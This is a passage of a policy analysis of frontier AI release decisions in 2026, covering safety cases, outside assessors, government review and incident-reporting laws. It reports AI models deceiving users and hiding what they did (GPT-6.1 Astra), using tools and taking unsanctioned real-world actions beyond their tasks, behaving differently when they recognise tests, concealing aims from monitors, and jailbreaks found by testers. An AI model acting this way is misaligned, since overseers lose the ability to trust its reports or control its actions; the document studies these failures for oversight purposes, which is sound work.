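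- **Astra will not cause such harm on its own.** The evidence is the conduct tests and the simulation, with monitoring as a second barrier. It assumes that Astra behaves in real use as it did in the tests.

The release is acceptable only if both claims hold. If each is 95% likely and they are independent, the chance that both hold is about 90%. With four such claims, it would be 81%. Within a claim, by contrast, adding barriers reduces the risk. If good conduct fails in 10% of dangerous situations and monitoring misses 20% of those failures, harm occurs in 2% of dangerous situations. But both barriers can fail for the same reason, for instance if a model behaves well under test and conceals its aims from monitors. A good safety case therefore includes a search for such shared causes.

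OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less information about its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's does. The company released Astra anyway because it regards the model's own conduct as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. In OpenAI's tests, Astra respected restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company said made it confident enough to proceed. OpenAI also cited stronger refusals, new monitoring that can stop a task in the public product, and its decision to initially limit the most advanced hacking functions to vetted users. It accepted that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

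The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is the weak point in this reasoning. Agents running that model had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in seven weeks earlier, so behaving better than it did is a low standard. A more capable model can also do more damage each time it misbehaves. If Astra misbehaves half as often but does twice the harm each time, the expected harm stays the same.

The news site Transformer described Astra as a model that researchers cannot understand or confidently control, and raised the possibility that it only pretends to behave well in tests. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had made unjustified claims about Astra's alignment and what it cannot do. After the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable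 elsewhere. That warning should have been in the written decision from the start.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A decision can also go wrong because people disagree about which safeguards the rules require. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped the safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour that its framework required at that level, and had so broken a new California law that holds developers to their published safety plans.

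OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only when a model had both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect ones.

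The watchdog's reading seems closer to the text, which ties the requirement to the High rating and to large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI's exception is reasonable, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to disable a monitor. But a developer should write such an exception into its rules before testing the model it covers. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the model met the condition or the company reinterpreted it.

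### Why tests miss failures

Testers can have too little time before release. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, and only two of those days included fast access to a version that showed its reasoning. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour had little value as evidence because the testing period was short and the model was frequently aware of being tested. AISI did not complete its planned tests of how well monitors can follow Astra through longer tasks. Some abilities also take a long time to appear. The browser attack took 41 hours in total, so a tester with three days could not finish two such attempts in a row. A developer can gain time by starting tests on earlier versions and leaving only the final retests for the end. It should base the launch date on when the planned tests will be finished.

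Small changes made after testing can greatly affect a system's behaviour. In the office tests, giving GPT-5.6 Sol a written policy on when to ask the user for approval cut its failure rate from 18.8% to 8.0%, without any change to the model. A developer that edits those instructions after testing can no longer rely on the old result. Changes to the tests can also affect the results. When OpenAI ran slightly updated versions of its conduct tests later in September, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attacking the decoys rose from 55.4% to 59.6%. The written decision should therefore identify the exact model, instructions, filters and test versions. New training calls for fresh capability, conduct and jailbreak tests, while a new filter mainly calls for fresh attacks and a check on harmless requests.

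**Models that recognise tests.** In Apollo Research's tests, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% of runs at a high reasoning setting and in 51% at the highest. In the simulation of Codex tasks it did so in 9.6%, against 0.76% in the original conversations. Suppose testers see misbehaviour in a share *r* of runs, the model recognises the test in a share *e*, and it always behaves well when it does. The rate in real use is then:

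**r / (1 − e)**

If *r* is 1% and *e* is 50%, the real rate is 2%. For the simulation, the correction is only about 11%. OpenAI also left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This check is useful, but it cannot catch a model that recognises a test without mentioning it in writing.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's exercise, Astra often considered that the targets might be simulated, and it may have attacked some of them for that reason. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results. AISI also warned that models from other developers had wrongly described their surroundings as simulated before attacking real systems.

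Astra's 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks amount to a rate of 0.063%. If public use had the same rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. The simulation was also too small to rule out rarer and worse failures, so the decision to release has to include a plan for detecting them afterwards.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, the release that OpenAI cancelled

Less than four weeks after launching Astra, OpenAI shelved its successor because of test results. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

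*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. GPT-6.1 Astra did not follow its instructions closely enough. It used outside tools and services and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission. It was also more deceptive and tried to hide what it had or had not done. These two faults are worse together because users who receive false reports cannot correct a model that oversteps.

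The cancellation is good evidence that conduct tests can stop a release even when the new model is more capable and a launch is weeks away. It also shows that a better result for one version does not guarantee one for the next, since OpenAI had just described Astra as its most aligned model. But OpenAI's framework contains no pass mark for honesty or for staying within a task, so nobody outside the company could have known in advance what result would block a release. Cancelling was probably easier because OpenAI was already selling a strong new model.

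Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI was just as free to go ahead with the model as to cancel it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. It rated both models Critical in cybersecurity, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement, a level that GPT-6 Astra had not reached in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which the September card did not have. After a cancellation, the most useful evidence would be the scores of the cancelled model and its replacement on the same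 tests, along with the pass mark that the cancelled model missed.

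## What outside assessors can check at each stage

Readers of a system card mostly have to trust the developer's account of its own tests, but an external assessor can check part of that account. The word "audit" often covers three jobs that need different access. A tester tests a model before release. A compliance auditor examines records to see whether the company followed its own safety policy. An embedded assessor works inside the company and can follow models through training and internal use.

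| Job | Access it needs | Time it takes | What is lost if it starts after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The near-final model, with and without safeguards, and preferably its written reasoning | Days to a few weeks | The chance to repair a weakness before the public can exploit it |
| Auditing against the policy | Test records, approvals, dated versions of the policy, and staff who can answer questions | Probably weeks, repeated about once a year | The chance to stop a release that breaks the policy |
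| Review from inside | Intermediate versions of models, training data, monitoring records and internal discussions | Weeks to months, or without an end date | Warning of faults in training and internal use |

Delay harms audits least, because assessors can still tell from good records who approved what a year earlier. Late testing is most harmful when a model's weights are open, because the developer can't repair released copies.

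### Testing in a short window

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to examine deception, hacking, planning of laboratory work and the ability to work alone for long periods.

METR (2026) had 10 business days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through an API. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It used five tasks, including a version of a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text for the system card. METR stated that it had not checked compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or tried to judge the model's alignment, though a reader who sees only METR's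 name in the system card could easily assume it had done both.

Giving assessors more days would not always help, because their tasks may be too easy to show a model's limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to show an upper limit. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Testers need to build harder tasks before they receive a model, because they won't have time once testing begins.

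Britain's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models for developers under voluntary agreements. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement, in May 2025 AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse. It worked on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in weekly rounds, using non-public tools. Weekly rounds suit this work because the developer can fix a weakness and have AISI test the fix soon afterwards.

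AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across many different requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that AISI could not verify the final configuration. The finding led OpenAI to change a safeguard, but AISI did not attack the model again in time, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the change was sufficient. Developers should therefore reserve time for outsiders to test the repair as well as the original model.

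A short assessment period can expose a weakness, as it did here, but a few days without problems provide little evidence about how a model behaves.

Outside testing can cause harm. AISI gave Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off, a hacking exercise in a simulated network and deliberately left live internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. A developer that gives outside testers a model without safeguards should check their sandbox as carefully as its own.

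### Auditing a company against its own policy

A compliance auditor checks whether the company ran the required tests on the right version of a model and whether the right people approved the result. The auditor does not have to decide how dangerous the model is. Anthropic promises to commission such a review about once a year, limited to the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with a weak policy could pass this kind of audit, and a company could fail one for something fairly harmless, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, as Anthropic once did.

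In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and a watchdog group interpreted the same safeguard requirement differently. A yearly audit would have come too late to settle the dispute, but an auditor could have asked OpenAI before the launch which interpretation it was using and why. Developers could get much of the benefit of such a pre-launch check by asking an auditor for a written opinion whenever a release depends on an ambiguous rule.

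Auditing of frontier developers is still a young field. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the auditing institute AVERI in January 2026. In its founding framework, AVERI argued that credible audits need deep access and defined four AI Assurance Levels (*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). A common scale could help readers distinguish a quick look at documents from a thorough investigation.

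Anthropic's policy provides separately for external review of its risk reports, in which reviewers judge the substance. This review is compulsory only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the reviewers and can request a review in other cases. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments may therefore appear 37 days after the board received the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board considers the report, which would make the review much more useful for decisions.

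### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

Before METR had employee-like access, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) on misalignment in high-stakes settings, where AI systems with access to important assets might carry out sabotage. The report based its argument on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert abilities and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

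Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded, but they based this more on the models' limited capabilities than on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

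For anyone planning the next release, the reason a model was judged safe matters more than the judgment itself. If the model is safe because it is not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the same argument may fail for its successor. Evidence that the safeguards worked would be more likely to apply to the successor too.

The reviewers saw examples withheld from the public report, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

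Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication review. This is evidence that Anthropic was willing to allow criticism to be published in this case. A veto is still a serious defect, because readers do not know whether a company has blocked other reviews.

The review appeared on 20 October, 97 days after the July date that the risk report covered. By then METR had published its summary of the tests on Opus 5.5, a newer model. A review this late cannot inform the decision to release the models it discusses, though it can improve the next risk report.

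METR had more access for its next review of the same risk report, which covered the section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers could check less of the reasoning this time. According to the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that redactions had occurred, and list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. It also acknowledged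 that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached different conclusions had they seen it.

### Assessors inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It also pointed out that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A tester with API access cannot find out whether the company's monitors cover every internal use, or what staff do when an alarm goes off.

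A pilot earlier in the year separated outside review from launch dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risk from AI agents inside the companies during a fixed four-week period.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require what it describes as narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to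 publish.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found the three break-ins it reported in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting the complete records requested for METR's review, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, so the request uncovered it before METR had read the records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

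On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each covering a different subject.

| Agreement | Scope | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | METR's risk assessments, after any redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models covertly undermine their developers and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, including questions Apollo Research could not assess |
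| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, probably followed by a test of its monitors | METR's findings, after any redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, studying how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

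All four organisations at OpenAI can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms from Apollo Research. OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

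Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of what happens when an assessor and a developer disagree. If OpenAI refuses access or redacts part of the report, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted report. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which access requests OpenAI declined.

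Its ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from an unreleased research model. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the agreements fell short of the promise. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo Research considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

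Anthropic's arrangement therefore gives assessors better access, although METR's November assessment shows how much can still be removed before publication. OpenAI's advantage is that it uses several teams with different methods, so they are less likely to all miss the same fault. Neither company has given an assessor the power to stop a release.

### Can a dependent assessor be a real check?

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

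Part of this objection can be answered. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need fees from the companies it assesses. Anthropic's policy also bars people from reviewing its risk reports if they have a financial interest in the company, or if their family members, partners or housemates work there, though it allows friendships and shared offices. METR published its disagreement about the early warning threshold three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, which would be unlikely if it wrote only what Anthropic wanted to hear.

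Dependence on access is harder to remove. Even a well-funded assessor can't work if the company withdraws its permission, so it may soften its criticism without realizing it. Using several assessors helps a little, because the others could still report if the company ended one agreement, but a legal right of access would help much more.

Embedding assessors also addresses some of the complaints about shallow work, because an assessor who has followed a model through training doesn't start from nothing two weeks before launch. But it doesn't make up for having too few assessors. Six people can read only a tiny sample of a large company's records, so they depend on automated searches that can miss things, as Anthropic's did. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face also stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

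Assessors with more access have more secrets to protect. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Assessors can reduce this risk by working on the company's own equipment, but the company can then control what they see.

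The objection that assessors merely lend approval depends on how likely they are to find a serious flaw and tell the public. Let *p* be the chance that a model has such a flaw, and *s* the chance that the assessor finds and reports it if it exists. If the assessor never raises a false alarm, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is:

**p(1 − s) / (1 − p·s)**

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious flaw. If the assessor would find and report half of all serious flaws, a clean report lowers that chance to about 5.3%. If the company would keep half of those findings from the public, only a quarter of serious flaws would be made public, and a clean public report lowers the chance to about 7.7%. A hurried test that would reveal only one flaw in ten lowers it to 9.1%. A company that advertises such a test as proof of safety is misleading people, even if everything in the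 assessor's report is true.

Assessors can limit this by stating exactly what they checked. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer make specific safety claims and that the evaluator publicly try to verify or falsify each one. Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions. A developer could keep the final decision but name, before the assessment begins, the findings that would put a release on hold, and promise to publish its reasons if it goes ahead despite one of them.

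## Government review and legal deadlines around release

A government can sometimes stop a release, which external assessors cannot do. In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to take two models offline three days after releasing them. Developers must also give governments documents before or at release and reports after an incident, each with its own deadline.

### What the June 2026 order asks for

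President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It created a review that companies can choose to join before they release a model. An earlier version set the review period at 90 days, but Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the final order cut it to 30.

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design the review, which works as follows:

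1. The government runs classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer together select the partners that will get early access.

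The order counts the 30 days back from the limited release, although news reports often described them as coming before public release. This can make the whole process longer. If a developer uses all 30 days and then runs a limited release for six weeks, the public gets the model 72 days after the government did, compared with 42 days if the review could overlap with the limited release.

The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It sets no deadline for the government to give an opinion, and no consequence if the opinion is unfavourable. On paper, then, the review cannot block a release, but it gives the government time to test the model and try to persuade the developer to change its plans. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted how much machinery it sets up, including the NSA's classified tests.

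Another part of the order uses the waiting time for the kind of work an adaptation buffer is meant for. It gave agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

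### From the order to the December deadlines

| Date in 2026 | Event | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | Voluntary for companies |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's decision |
| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic takes them offline | Binding, under export controls |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers | Government request |
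| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for a small group of defenders | Partial lifting of the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic is restoring access to both models | Controls lifted |
| 3 August | An official confirms that the review framework is final | Voluntary |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord on controls and audits | Voluntary |
| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines under the accord | Voluntary |

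**The Anthropic directive.** Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to selected users and offered Fable 5, a limited version, for general use. Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocked help with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

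Fortune (2026) reported that the directive applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals. Its older models stayed available. A report in SecurityWeek described the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

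The Commerce Department used its export-control powers, which are separate from the executive order. The order's section on frontier models expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing, but it did not limit the department's existing powers. A developer planning a US release therefore has to consider both the voluntary review and a possible binding directive.

**The GPT-5.6 Sol release.** Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that only customers approved by the administration could use it, and that OpenAI had not named any of them. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. It also said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold, presumably the Critical level, since OpenAI had rated the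 model High. OpenAI still cited unforeseen risks as a reason for a phased release.

No public account mentions a binding order against OpenAI. But the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its agreement does not show that it felt free to refuse. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to the public after the government gave its go-ahead.

On the same day as the OpenAI announcement, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer model, stayed offline. Although Mythos 5 is the more capable model, restoring it first makes some sense because a few vetted organisations are less likely to misuse a strong model than the general public is to misuse a weaker one.

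Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". The Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department had never explained the controls. Other developers therefore could not learn which safeguard had failed or what repair had satisfied the government.

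### A framework that only some companies have read

The agencies finished the framework for the voluntary review roughly on schedule. On 3 August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but its official source gave no details of the contents. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the government had still not published the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

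Conner asked which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question affects the order of testing because Britain's AISI tests some American models before release. A developer that couldn't share a model with foreign governments during the US review would have to postpone or skip those tests.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three unnamed people who said that the review would focus on the top models from US developers and exempt open-weight models. At the time, open models were less capable than the best American ones.

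That is a weak reason for the exemption, because a capability threshold would already exclude the weaker models. The exemption matters only for open-weight models that cross the threshold, and a check before release would be most valuable for those models because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards.

### The accord and its first deadlines

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a start. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations only vaguely.

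The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company, with SpaceX now named in place of xAI, has agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls.
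- Also by 31 January, aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor in December, release several models in the spring, and receive the first findings in the summer. For the audit to affect releases, the company would have to schedule it before a particular gate.

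### Which laws apply in December 2026

The binding duties come mainly from two US states, the European Union and China. They apply to different companies and started at different times.

| Law | Who it mainly covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
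| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk | Model duties since 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | In effect since 15 August 2023 |

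Providers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties are mandatory, and a provider that has not signed must show compliance in some other way.

The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) describes a December 2025 order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury noted a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override some of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers should plan to comply with California's law now, and with New York's from January, unless a court or Congress intervenes.

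### Duties before release

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they review whether their safeguards are adequate before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they have notified the office of it.

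California's rules cover internal deployment, which most other release rules do not cover. But quarterly reporting is slow compared with companies' internal reviews. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use, so a summary could reach the state months after the decision.

California's law lets a developer change its framework but requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer can therefore weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker version and publish the reason a few weeks later. The law does not specify how strong the framework must be, and it omits the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

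The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The agreed amendments replaced that ban with duties close to California's. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a critical essay, summed up the change as "mandatory safety duties out, transparency requirements in". The ban would have set a legal condition on release, although the developer would still have been the first to judge what counted as unreasonable.

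The EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, its test for systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers usually know before training ends that a model will exceed this amount, so the duty to notify can begin well before the model is ready for release. Providers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and protect the models against theft.

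Of the four jurisdictions, only China requires providers to complete a government process before a public launch. If a generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every public chatbot. It does not apply to research or internal use as long as the provider does not offer the service to the public in mainland China.

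Under the accompanying technical standard, the provider draws at least 1,000 test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The standard mostly covers content risks, including political content, discrimination and violations of privacy, so passing gives little evidence about whether a model could break into a network.

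### Duties at release

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets, but they must describe and justify what they removed.

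The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, copying or modification, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving the model to 20 customers for their ordinary work probably counts as deployment, while giving it to a red-teaming company does not. A developer should therefore have its transparency report ready for the limited release rather than general availability.

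The EU duty also depends on when a model first reaches the market, which can happen before its public release. Signatories of the Code of Practice give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on the model's risks and safeguards by that time. If they act in good faith and send an interim report, they can deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The AI Office could therefore receive the full report up to three weeks after customers get access to the model.

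The Code lists staged access, including holding back the weights at first, as an optional safeguard and sets no minimum length for any stage. A signatory must update its report when the model's use or abilities change materially, and must do so beforehand if it makes the change itself. Expanding access from a few vetted defenders to the whole public could easily be such a change, in which case the signatory would have to update its report before the public release.

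### Deadlines after an incident

The deadlines below are for a first report.

| Rule | What has happened | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | An incident with imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that it occurred |
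| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | A major incident on a network | 4 hours, or 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure |

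The Code sets the EU deadlines, which start when the provider learns that its model was involved in an incident. The Act only requires a report "without undue delay". China's hourly deadlines apply to network operators in general, not specifically to AI models. China's generative AI rules separately require providers to act promptly against illegal content and report it.

Penalties under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeated violations, and the EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, only the EU fine is comparable to the value of launching a month earlier. At $20 billion in revenue, that fine could reach $600 million.

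The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the EU Code gives the provider five days to report the theft. SB 53 counts theft of the weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the company might not have to report it to California, even though no later safeguard can reverse the theft.

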